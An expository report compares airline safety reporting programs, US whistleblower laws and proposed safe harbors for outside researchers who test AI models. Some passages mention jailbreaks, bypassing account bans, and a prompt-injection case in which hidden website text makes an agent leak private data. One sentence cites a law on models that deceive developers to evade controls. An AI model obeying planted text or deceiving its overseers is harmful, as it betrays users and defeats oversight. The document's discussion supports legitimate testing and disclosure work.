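Because NASA's system does not bind employers, many airlines run their own Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which pilots can admit mistakes without fear of punishment. By late 2008, American Airlines had run one for 14 years, and other carriers had copied it. The rules required the programs to be renewed every two years, and when those at American, Comair and US Airways came up for renewal in late 2008, pilots' participation lapsed at all three. Delta's pilots had stopped taking part in 2006.

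Flight Safety Foundation (2009) traces each lapse to a dispute over whether the airline was fair to people who filed reports. According to NBC DFW, the pilots' union at American accused the company of disciplining captains for inadvertent errors and sought stronger job protection for those who reported. Both sides said they supported the program. Delta and its pilots agreed in January 2009 to restore their program in revised form, after more than two years without one.

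These disputes show that years of successful reporting did not keep a program going once the pilots' representatives believed that people could lose their jobs because of reports. The union may have had other motives. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines' Safety Program Demise* (2008) says that the program at American ended during contract negotiations, when each side had reason to withhold something the other wanted. Pilots at these airlines could still report to NASA, so the lapses do not mean that pilots stopped reporting.

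The pilots could bargain because they had a union and the airline wanted their reports. An outside AI researcher who distrusts a developer's promises can also stop reporting, but the developer may not notice.

### AI incident reporting in late 2026

The new AI laws put the duty to report on companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will require large developers to report to the state within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European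 Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

California exempts these reports from its public records law, and the EU act requires authorities to protect trade secrets. But the government knows which company reported, and California's emergency office may pass reports to other state agencies. The California act has no equivalent of section 91.25 to stop the state from using a report against the company that filed it.

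None of the three laws gives an engineer immunity for reporting their own mistake. California's act protects some employees from retaliation for reporting dangers, but an engineer who admits to misconfiguring a safeguard gets no waiver like the one pilots get.

The laws also leave out many near misses, which make up most of what NASA collects. Under California's definition, a theft of model weights (the files that make up a trained model) or a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The main exception is that a company must report a model that deceives it to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The EU act also defines a serious incident by harm that has occurred, such as a death or a major disruption of critical infrastructure.

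A developer that narrowly avoids a disaster may therefore be free to warn its own staff and no one else, as United did in 1974. Voluntary sharing fills part of this gap. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts submissions from anyone but relies largely on press reports, so it misses events that companies never made public. Neither the Forum nor the database can waive a penalty for someone who reports a mistake.

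A confidential reporting system modeled on NASA's would suit the companies' own engineers, who make inadvertent mistakes and know about near misses. It would help outside testers much less, because the FAA's waiver excludes deliberate violations, and a red teamer who breaks a chatbot's terms of service does so deliberately.

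## Corporate whistleblower laws: what happened to those who used them

Employees who report fraud usually accuse their own employer, so their main risk is retaliation. A regulator's promise of leniency, like the FAA's waiver for pilots, does not address that risk. US law lets them bring a claim against an employer that retaliates, earn an award for a confidential tip, and receive a share of the money from a lawsuit on the government's behalf. Thousands of people have used these laws, and researchers have studied how their cases ended and, for some, what happened to their careers.

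### Three laws

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act prohibits publicly traded companies from punishing employees who report suspected fraud or violations of securities rules to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. Employees who are wrong about the violation are still protected if their belief was reasonable. An employee who wins a claim can get the job back, along with lost pay and legal costs, but the act offers no reward.

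Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must pay anyone who voluntarily gives it original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The payment is 10 to 30 percent of what the agency collects. The SEC generally has to keep the person's identity confidential, and someone with a lawyer can submit a tip anonymously. The act also lets whistleblowers sue for double their lost pay if their employer retaliates.

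The False Claims Act dates from 1863, when suppliers were cheating the Union Army. It lets a private person who knows of fraud against the government sue on the government's behalf (a qui tam suit). The court keeps the suit secret at first, often for about two years, so that the Justice Department can investigate without alerting the company. A whistleblower whose suit succeeds receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the department joined the case, and 25 to 30 percent if it did not.

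None of these laws covers AI safety as such. To be protected, an engineer who reports a dangerous model would have to connect the danger to something like misleading investors or defrauding the government. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act is meant to fill this gap.

### One employee's claim

In 2011 Trevor Murray was a research strategist at the bank UBS, where he wrote reports on securities backed by commercial mortgages. SEC rules required him to certify that the reports expressed his own views. Murray said that leaders of the trading desk pressed him to slant the reports in the desk's favor, and he told his supervisor. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong review, soon recommended that UBS remove him from its headcount or move him to another job. UBS fired Murray in February 2012.

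A Sarbanes-Oxley claim begins at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the part of the Labor Department best known for workplace safety. The employee has to show four things:

- The employee made a report that the act protects.
- The employer knew about it.
- The employer then did something unfavorable to the employee.
- The report was a contributing factor in that decision.

The employer can still win by proving, with "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have made the same decision anyway. That is a harder standard than employers face under most employment laws.

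OSHA is supposed to issue its findings within 60 days and can order the employer to reinstate the employee immediately. *Unfulfilled Expectations*, Moberly's 2007 study of these claims, reports that investigations took an average of 127 days in fiscal 2005. Either side can challenge the findings in a fresh hearing before an administrative law judge at the Labor Department, then appeal to the department's review board and a federal appeals court. If the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days, the employee may take the claim to a federal trial court.

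Murray sued UBS, which argued that it had dismissed him because of financial difficulties. In 2017 a jury found for Murray, and the judge awarded him nearly $1 million plus about $1.8 million in legal fees. An appeals court threw out the verdict in 2022 because the judge had not told jurors that Murray needed to prove retaliatory intent. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. Employees must show that their report contributed to the employer's decision, but not that the employer bore them ill will. This matters because a manager may dismiss an inconvenient employee without wanting revenge, and because the company holds most of the evidence of its managers' motives.

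In February 2025, 13 years after Murray lost his job, the appeals court threw out the verdict again and ordered a new trial. The trial judge had described a contributing factor as one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire Murray. The appeals court thought jurors could have taken this to mean that he should win even if his report had not actually affected the decision. According to Moberly, the Labor Department's review board had used nearly the same wording in its own cases.

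### How many claimants win

Moberly examined every Sarbanes-Oxley decision that OSHA and the administrative law judges issued in roughly the first three years, more than 700. OSHA ruled on 361 employees' claims and found for 13, or 3.6 percent. The judges found for 6 of 93. Employees won 9.8 percent of OSHA's rulings under the law for airline employees who report safety problems. Congress had copied that law's procedures into Sarbanes-Oxley.

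Most employees who lost never got a decision on whether the company had retaliated. OSHA rejected 66.7 percent of cases, and the judges 95.2 percent, because the employee had broken a procedural rule or because the claim fell outside the act. A third of the employees who lost before a judge had missed the filing deadline, which was 90 days until Congress extended it to 180 in 2010.

When OSHA considered whether the report had contributed to the punishment, it found for the employee in 10.7 percent of cases. Judges found for the employee in 55.6 percent, but they considered the question in only a handful of cases. Moberly concluded that OSHA was misapplying a standard of proof that favors employees, and suggested that a lack of money for investigations was part of the reason.

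By June 2010 the Labor Department had upheld 25 claims and dismissed 1,066, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2010). Employers' lawyers blamed the quality of the complaints. Moberly could not determine how many of the early claims deserved to win, so the low success rate alone does not show that the department was unfair.

The table compares Moberly's figures for OSHA with totals calculated from OSHA's statistics for fiscal 2018 to 2023.

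| Outcome at OSHA | 2002–2005 (491 claims) | 2018–2023 (803 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling for the employee | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Settlement | 11.6% | 19.4% |
| Ruling for the employer or dismissal | 70.9% | 58.0% |
| Employee withdrew | 14.7% | 10.3% |
| Employee moved the claim to federal court | Not listed separately | 11.1% |

Rulings for employees are still very rare, but about one claimant in five now gets either a favorable ruling or a settlement. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, also found favorable outcomes in about a fifth of cases across all the whistleblower laws that OSHA enforced in fiscal 2007, nearly all of them settlements. A settlement may give an employee years of pay or only a small sum that costs the company less than a hearing. OSHA declined to give Moberly the amounts, so nobody can tell from these counts how well the process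 compensates people.

### What happened to their careers

There is much more information about people who sued under the False Claims Act, because most of their lawsuits eventually become public. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) combined court documents, profiles on a professional networking site and background checks on up to 1,168 employees.

Among employees who had complained internally before suing, 37 percent said the company had fired them, 16 percent reported harassment and 6 percent reported a demotion. Only about a fifth reported no retaliation. These figures come from plaintiffs' own accounts of disputes that reached court, so they probably overstate how often companies punish employees who complain.

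The researchers found career profiles for 89 of the whistleblowers, who took an average of 1.1 years to find another job. The new job was at least as good as the old one for 52 percent and worse for 10 percent, while 21 percent became self-employed. None of the six senior executives in the sample moved to an equal or better job. People whose careers collapsed may be less likely to have a profile, in which case the true outcomes were worse.

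To estimate lost income, Dey and colleagues matched 86 whistleblowers with coworkers of similar age and position. They did not know anyone's pay, so they used the median income of the neighborhood where each person lived. Whistleblowers ended up in neighborhoods where incomes were 7.3 to 8.6 percent lower than in their coworkers' neighborhoods, a gap of up to about $6,500 a year that persisted for ten years. The two groups did not differ in bankruptcies, divorces or traffic offenses. The matching makes this estimate better than a before-and-after comparison, but people who decide to sue may differ from their coworkers in ways that also affect their careers.

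The researchers concluded that the rewards largely made up for these losses. They calculated an expected reward of about $140,000 by multiplying the share of suits that settled (18.5 percent), the average settlement ($3.8 million) and the whistleblower's typical share (20 percent). That would cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 21 years. But by the same figures, more than four-fifths of suits produce no settlement, and whistleblowers who do receive a reward wait an average of four years after filing. An employee without savings may reasonably decide against taking that risk, especially if it is likely to begin with a year out of work.

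### Whether protection and money increase reporting

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied how frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. According to Dey and colleagues' summary, employees exposed 17 percent of the 216 cases, more than any other group. Auditors exposed 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and employees can often use the False Claims Act, employees exposed 41 percent of frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. This correlation doesn't establish that the Act caused the difference, because health care companies differ from others in many ways. For example, their employees may find it easier to recognize a false bill.

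Dey and colleagues provide better evidence that financial rewards encourage whistleblowers to sue. Three federal appeals court rulings, in 1994, 2002 and 2007, increased what whistleblowers could expect to receive in some parts of the country. The researchers compared the change in the number of lawsuits there with the change elsewhere. Whistleblowers filed 6.9 percent more lawsuits in the districts the rulings covered. The number of lawsuits the government filed on its own changed much less, so more aggressive prosecutors are unlikely to have caused the whole increase. This is a causal estimate, but it rests on only three rulings.

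Reducing the harm from retaliation also leads to more reports. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that after large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, which found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effects were concentrated at companies where retaliation seemed more likely. The study is probably the best causal evidence that fear of losing a job keeps employees quiet, because benefit levels do not depend on what any one company is hiding. In the decision model, higher benefits reduce L, the loss from dismissal, without making dismissal less likely. A fund that paid the living expenses of AI employees who lost their jobs after reporting a danger could work in the same way.

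More reporting may also deter misconduct. Chicago Booth describes research by Heemin Lee, who estimated that exposure to state versions of the False Claims Act reduced a company's probability of accounting fraud by 7 percent. The SEC's program had a similar effect. Lee compared affected companies with unaffected ones, which supports a causal reading, but researchers can count only detected frauds.

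Jaron Wilde (2017) studied companies after an employee filed a whistleblower complaint against them with OSHA. Compared with similar companies, they went on to misreport less in their accounts and avoid tax less aggressively. This is weaker evidence of cause and effect, because an accused company may also be replacing its managers or dealing with a regulator, and either could improve its accounting.

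### Contractors, internal reports and secrecy agreements

A whistleblower's protection can depend on who employs them, whom they told and what they signed. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the two whistleblowers had worked for private companies that managed Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds were public companies but had no employees, so a law that covered only public companies' employees would have protected nobody who worked on them. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that Sarbanes-Oxley also covers employees of a public company's private contractors. Labor Department judges had consistently ruled the opposite way in the cases Moberly studied.

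An evaluator whose employer contracts with a publicly traded AI developer might therefore have a claim if the employer punished them for reporting fraud by the developer. The ruling does not obviously help the evaluation organization itself if the developer ends the contract.

Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, reported suspected securities violations to senior management, and the company fired him. He had not reported them to the SEC, and he missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. He sued under Dodd-Frank, which allows more time and provides larger damages. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who has reported to the SEC. Employees who tell only their manager can still use Sarbanes-Oxley if they meet its short deadline, but to sue under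 Dodd-Frank they have to report to the SEC before the employer retaliates.

SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the SEC about a possible violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC first enforced it against such an agreement in 2015. The engineering company KBR had required witnesses in internal investigations to get permission from its lawyers before discussing the investigations. The SEC knew of no one the requirement had kept from reporting, but the wording alone was enough to violate the rule. The rule also applies to private companies, so whistleblowers could invoke it in 2024 when they complained to the SEC about OpenAI's exit agreements.

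In fiscal 2024 the SEC brought 11 actions for impeding whistleblowers, more than in any earlier year, and one led to an $18 million penalty. Unlike a retaliation claim, such an action does not require an employee to lose a job first. But the rule behind these actions protects only communication with the SEC, so it does not cover an employee who takes a safety concern to a journalist or an outside researcher.

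### False claims and bypassed employers

Critics argue that rewards attract baseless accusations, and some people do misuse the programs. Two individuals sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips the SEC received in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The agency can permanently bar anyone who files three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five people that year.

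A better test is whether the quality of cases falls when rewards rise. Dey and colleagues found that after the three appeals court rulings, the Justice Department investigated the average case for 36.5 percent longer. The share of cases it joined rose by about 3 percent, as did the share that ended in a settlement. If the larger rewards had attracted mostly worthless lawsuits, the department should have dropped cases sooner and joined a smaller share of them.

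The settlement figure is the weakest part of this evidence. The 1994 ruling limited the department's power to block settlements in cases it had not joined, so some cases may have settled because settling had become easier. Most suits still fail, which Dey and colleagues take as a sign that most lack merit or strong enough evidence. Even if the average suit is weak, the study suggests that higher rewards do not make it weaker.

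Larger rewards did not measurably change the share of whistleblowers who reported internally first. This matters because critics object that employees who hope for a reward will go straight to the authorities, leaving the company no chance to fix the problem. Only half of whistleblowers had first reported internally, according to a 2019 version of the study (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019). In the 2021 study, the range of plausible effects on that share ran from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.3, which rules out a large shift among people who sued. Suits from employees who had skipped the internal report were slightly more likely to settle, at about 30 percent compared with 25, so skipping it was not a sign of a frivolous claim.

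Whistleblowers who reported internally said the company had ignored the issue in 60 percent of cases and had opened an investigation in only 6 percent. Companies that resolve complaints well would rarely appear in these data, because their employees would have no reason to sue. The study therefore cannot show whether rewards reduce the number of problems that companies hear about and fix without a lawsuit.

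The SEC tries to encourage internal reporting by allowing larger awards for employees who used their company's own system, but they must still tell the agency directly. In May 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the SEC's refusal to pay a woman who had complained to her company but had not sent the information to the agency within 120 days (Bloomberg Law, *Whistleblower Who Reported Internally Loses Bid for SEC Award*, 2026).

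Rewards could also tempt someone to wait while a fraud grows, or to profit from one they helped commit. The SEC can reduce an award for either reason, and in fiscal 2025 it reduced eight for unreasonable delay and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or benefited from it.

### The programs in 2026

In fiscal 2025, the SEC denied awards to 275 people and awarded a little over $60 million to 48, the lowest annual total since 2017, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. The agency then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. Its chair, Paul Atkins, has argued that the program creates "perverse incentives", according to *Trump's SEC Is Moving to Silence Investor Whistleblowers* (2026) in the left-wing magazine Jacobin. Former SEC lawyers told Global Investigations Review (2026)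 that they saw the denials as part of a shift against whistleblowers under President Trump.

Awards then recovered, and by the end of fiscal 2026 the SEC had more than doubled the previous year's awards (Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives and runs a similar program, had denied more claims by mid-2026 than in any of the previous five full years. In September a law firm reported that the CFTC had granted 15 awards worth more than $158 million (Fuson (2026), in *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million*).

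Future awards depend on the cases regulators bring now. In fiscal 2026, the SEC's enforcement actions fell to 348 and the money it obtained to about $1.1 billion, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). A whistleblower with excellent information receives nothing if the agency does not pursue the case, and has to decide whether to risk a job before knowing if it will.

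In fiscal 2025 the government recovered more than $6.8 billion under the False Claims Act, and whistleblowers filed 1,297 lawsuits, both records, according to Brown, LLC's *DOJ Reports Record $6.8 Billion in False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026). But the act also faces a serious legal threat, because in 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that the Constitution does not allow private people to sue for the government in this way. Other courts had upheld such suits, but defendants are pressing that argument with new urgency, according to Brown, LLC's *Major Whistleblower Decisions of 2026* (2026).

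A Labor Department proposal for fiscal 2027 would leave OSHA with 76 whistleblower staff, about two-thirds of the current number, to handle complaints under the workplace safety law, according to a note on JD Supra. Other staff would apparently take over retaliation claims under the remaining laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley.

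## A safe harbor for outside researchers who test AI models

Outside researchers who test AI models lack legal protections like those for corporate whistleblowers, so the best-known plan to protect them depends on promises from developers. Longpre and colleagues, 23 people with experience in AI testing, security and law, published the plan in March 2024. They asked developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers (the legal safe harbor) or close their accounts (the technical safe harbor). Hundreds of researchers, practitioners and advocates signed an open letter in support.

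### Suspended accounts and informal testimony

Longpre and colleagues knew of four companies that had suspended accounts during public-interest research: OpenAI, Anthropic, the chatbot maker Inflection, and the image-generator maker Midjourney, which suspended the most. They withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so readers cannot check how many cases there were or what each researcher had done.

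In one public case, Reid Southen, an artist and one of the 23 authors, tested Midjourney and wrote with the scientist Gary Marcus about its "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It did not refund suspended users, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. The company also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account.

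Some companies' terms seemed to discourage research on copyright in particular. At the end of 2023, Midjourney warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed copyright at the company's expense, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Meta's Llama 2 license let the company end a user's access for using the model's output in intellectual property litigation. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI accused the newspaper of hacking ChatGPT to build its case.

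The evidence of a wider chilling effect is informal testimony. Longpre and colleagues discussed their experiences among themselves and with others in the field, then grouped what they heard into themes. They did not report how many people took part or how often each problem came up.

Many researchers reportedly waited for someone else to test a model first, then kept their own work within the same limits. Some might choose milder tests, such as text prompts instead of attempts to produce disturbing images. Others shared sensitive findings only with close contacts because they did not know what they could safely publish. There was a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped an applicant get into its research programs. In a talk about the proposal, Longpre said that researchers may also worry about their chances of being hired by the companies they test.

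OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, according to the same discussions, and most research focused on OpenAI's and Meta's models. Anyone can download Meta's Llama models and test them on their own computer, without an account to lose. This focus is consistent with researchers avoiding risky targets, but the models were also popular for other reasons, such as ChatGPT's huge number of users.

This testimony makes it likely that some people avoided useful work, but it isn't enough to estimate how much. Developers could provide better evidence, because they know how many accounts they suspended, how many of the owners described themselves as researchers, and how many accounts they reinstated.

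### Seven companies' policies in early 2024

The proposal came with a survey of the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Stanford HAI later called the companies' treatment of independent testing "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome".

Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had a process for appealing enforcement. Google and Inflection gave users some explanation when they blocked a request, but the other five companies gave no significant explanation. A researcher testing a model from one of those five might therefore not know which prompt had led to enforcement.

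OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta promised not to sue over security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account. Meta's promise also seemed to cover attempts to make Llama 2 leak its training data. None of the three originally protected researchers who got a model to produce hate speech or misinformation. Google had no legal safe harbor, according to the survey. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its models if testers reported any forbidden output immediately and used that output only to document the result, but it made no explicit legal promise.

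In late January 2024, after reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues considered this the closest any company had come to a full legal safe harbor, but found its scope ambiguous. The word "academic", for instance, might exclude a journalist or an artist like Southen. They had also emailed OpenAI to ask how its usage policy applied to research, and received no reply.

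### What the developer would promise

In the proposed legal safe harbor, the developer promises not to "threaten or bring" legal action against a good-faith researcher who follows its vulnerability disclosure policy. It makes sense to cover threats, because the security researchers in Doe and Whittaker's survey received many more threats than lawsuits. The four specific commitments match those in HackerOne's standard text for software: the developer treats the research as authorized under the CFAA and similar state laws, brings no DMCA claims, waives conflicting terms, and states that the researcher acted in good faith if someone else takes legal action.

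The proposal covers much more research than the software safe harbors do. The 2022 Justice Department policy covers only security flaws, but Longpre and colleagues included any unwanted behavior that a developer's usage policy normally forbids, such as racial bias, dangerous advice and hate speech.

A court, rather than the developer, would make the final decision on whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Researchers would not need permission before starting, but they could not be certain that the safe harbor protected them until any dispute was over.

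The technical safe harbor is worded more cautiously. The developer promises "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts that researchers use in good faith, and makes four commitments:

- It will not limit research because the findings may be against its interests.
- It will run an access program in which independent reviewers assess research proposals promptly and openly.
- It will offer a transparent appeal when it restricts an account for alleged misuse.
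- It will reinstate researchers whom it penalized for good-faith work.

The first commitment directly addresses the conflict of interest, but a researcher would struggle to enforce it, because a developer that dislikes a study can nearly always point to a prompt that broke its rules. The appeal is therefore essential, since it lets someone other than the developer ask whether the prompt was part of a legitimate test.

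### What the researcher would owe

In return, researchers may test only the systems the policy covers. They must promptly report the flaws they find and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publishing them would be illegal. They may not violate anyone's privacy, destroy data, disrupt the service or make it worse for other users. A researcher who comes across someone else's data has to stop testing, report it at once and delete every copy.

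These duties come from software security, where they work well for flaws the owner can repair, but they suit AI models less well. A developer may be able to block one jailbreak prompt within 90 days without having a general fix for the underlying weakness, and the same prompt may work on a competitor's model. The researcher then has to decide whom to tell and whether publishing would help the public or mainly people who want to misuse the models. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about basic questions, such as whether to notify a company before publishing.

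The first duty could also undermine the safe harbor. If the developer decides which systems are in scope, it can promise generous protection and then leave out its newest model. The proposal tries to stop developers from excluding types of behavior by stating that the protection covers output the usage policy forbids, but it has no similar rule for which products they must include.

### Approval in advance or appeal afterwards

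A developer that promises not to suspend researchers' accounts has to work out who the researchers are. Longpre and colleagues suggested doing this either by having trusted institutions approve researchers before they start or by having an independent reviewer hear appeals after a suspension.

Under prior approval, universities and nonprofits would decide who gets access. Each institution would receive its own API keys (codes that identify a customer's software to the developer), choose its own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse under those keys. The developer would no longer have to read every application, and could no longer favor friendly researchers. Longpre and colleagues cited the University of Michigan, which had acted as the intermediary for outside studies of Meta's social media data. They suggested a trial through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource,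 a US government pilot through which companies already gave researchers computing credits.

This could go wrong if developers picked only a few partners or excluded their critics. The institutions might also be stricter than the developers. A university that is responsible for everything its researchers do with a key has good reason to turn down a project on biological weapons, however careful the team.

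Under the second approach, anyone can begin work, and the developer reviews only accounts that cause concern. Longpre and colleagues sketched a version that also asks researchers to register first. Suppose a graduate student registers a two-month study of whether a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice on dieting. The registration form lists the student's university, API key, research topics, dates, and the parts of the usage policy that the tests will violate. In the third week, the developer's monitoring system flags the account.

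Staff find the form and check three things: whether the university is a recognized research institution, whether the flagged prompts match the registered topics and dates (prompts about explosives would not), and whether the student has broken the disclosure rules, for example by publishing a flaw early. If the student passes all three checks but the developer is still worried, it may suspend the account, but must give the university its reasons. The student can then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, under a fixed timetable such as 30 days. Someone who hasn't registered has none of this protection, and the developer can suspend them immediately.

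An appeal reduces the loss from a suspension but not the chance of one. In the earlier model, the researcher saw a 40 percent chance of losing an account worth $30,000. If a successful appeal cut that loss to $5,000, the expected loss would fall from $12,000 to $2,000. With an employer paying the legal bills, the total cost would be $5,000, and the study, worth $10,000, would go ahead. But a researcher who expects only half of appeals to succeed faces an expected loss of $7,000, which raises the total to $10,000 and leaves no reason to start. A developer would therefore need to publish the results of appeals to change what researchers do.

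Both approaches favor people with institutions behind them. Longpre and colleagues endorsed the Knight Institute's principle that protection should depend on what people do, not who they are. Their legal safe harbor follows this principle, but their sketch of the technical one does not, because it first checks whether a researcher is affiliated with a recognized institution. They wanted the recognized institutions to include nonprofits such as EleutherAI, a research group that began as an online community. Even so, Southen, who is listed on the paper without an affiliation, would probably have failed that check.

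### How far developers and officials had gone by late 2026

Three of the proposal's authors took it to policymakers in June 2024 in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024). They complained that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but that AI safety research had no such support. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary technical standards for the US government, later included a safe harbor for good-faith safety researchers in draft guidance for developers, which it had not finished by August 2026.

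In 2024 the Copyright Office took the view that ordinary testing through an account does not violate Section 1201 of the DMCA. This made the DMCA clause in the legal safe harbor less urgent, even though the Office had declined to recommend an exemption for AI research. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee had urged it to extend its security research exemption to AI safety.

The Office is considering whether to renew the existing exemption for security research, and took written comments until September 28, 2026. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) encouraged people who use frontier models in their research to say so in their comments, because the Office decides on the written record alone. Even if renewed, the exemption is no defense under other laws, as its text states.

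HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January. A company that adopts it makes much the same promises as in HackerOne's older safe harbor, but for AI research. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* page, the text covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures as well as tests of unintended output. This is very close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal but leaves out the technical half, since HackerOne's announced commitments do not include keeping researchers' accounts open.

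HackerOne wrote the text partly because the Justice Department had not extended its own policy. The company had asked the department how that policy applied to AI. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told a reporter that the policy's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*).

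The announcement named no company that had adopted the AI safe harbor. It ended with a list of prominent customers, including Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which readers could easily mistake for adopters. The older safe harbor is automatic, but each company has to switch on the AI version. A company that does so gets a badge on its program page, and only HackerOne's staff can switch the protection off again. Adopting it does not change the program's scope, so researchers still need to check whether the company has included its models.

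Anthropic runs its bug bounty (a program that pays for reports of flaws) on HackerOne. In May 2026, the AI safe harbor field in Anthropic's program record was blank. The record of its earlier disclosure program, now closed to new reports, listed the older safe harbor as active. The blank field may mean only that nobody had filled it in. Either way, Anthropic's current policy makes the company the sole judge of good faith, which conflicts with HackerOne's principles.

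### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI offer

The table describes published policies from 2025 and 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks in the public bounty? | No | No | Sent to a separate safety team |
| Other ways to report them | Dedicated safety channels | Dedicated email addresses | Email to the safety team |
| Paid tests of model safeguards | Private campaigns, by application | Special programs, some on unreleased systems | None mentioned in its security contact file |
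| Promise not to sue | None on the disclosure page, which refers to the bounty's rules | Yes, for security research that follows the policy | None in its security contact file |
| Who judges good faith | Not stated on the disclosure page | Anthropic alone | Not stated in its security contact file |
| Promise to keep accounts open | None on the disclosure page | None in its disclosure or bounty policy | None in its security contact file |

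Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) does not cover "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". The company asks people to report jailbreaks by email, with enough detail to reproduce them. But its promise not to sue applies to research conducted under the disclosure policy, which excludes such tests. A researcher who reports a jailbreak therefore admits to breaking the usage policy without a clear promise that the company won't sue.

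Other parts of Anthropic's policy are more generous. Anthropic generally presumes good faith when researchers follow its guidelines, and it will not share their names without consent unless the law requires it. If Anthropic changes the policy, the old version still applies to flaws already reported. Researchers may publish their findings, but under the bounty rules they are supposed to wait for the company's written confirmation, which has no deadline. The 2024 proposal would normally have let them publish after 90 days.

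In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems that do not count as security flaws. Much of it concerns agents, AI systems that take actions such as browsing the web or sending messages. For example, a researcher can report that text hidden on a website makes a user's agent leak private information, provided the attack works at least half the time. Researchers can also report ways around OpenAI's account bans. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and it can take specific steps to fix them.

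According to SecurityWeek, the safety bounty follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty, with some additions, so any legal protection in those rules should also cover the safety bounty. However, OpenAI's disclosure page does not repeat the wider safe harbor of 2024, so a researcher has to look for it in the bounty's rules. OpenAI also welcomes research on weaknesses in its models in its *Sharing & publication policy*, but the policy does not promise to leave the researcher's account open.

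OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders to break their safeguards, in programs where the companies choose the participants or the topics. OpenAI has run private campaigns on biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It also has a network of red teamers, selected by application, whom it hires for particular tasks, some for only five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many topics on an unreleased system. The company was interested in jailbreaks that could help someone misuse the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear purposes.

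These programs are useful, and for biological weapons a small group of known testers may be the right choice. But participants test what the developer wants tested. Someone who wants to test whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to poor people usually has to work under the ordinary terms of service. By late 2026, developers had therefore done the most where a safe harbor restricts them least. They were unlikely to sue researchers anyway, but they close accounts every day, so a promise not to close them is a greater restriction.

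### State AI laws and legitimate security work

Many security researchers now use AI models to test other systems, and a model's refusal can stop that work. Disclose.io, which campaigns for safe harbors, examined how ten AI bills in seven states affect this work. California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut had each enacted one of the bills by August 2026.

The bills regulate large developers, who must publish safety plans, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents. None of the bills makes security research an offense or makes researchers liable for anything, but they also lack a safe harbor for authorized security research that uses a frontier model. The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, had no such provision either.

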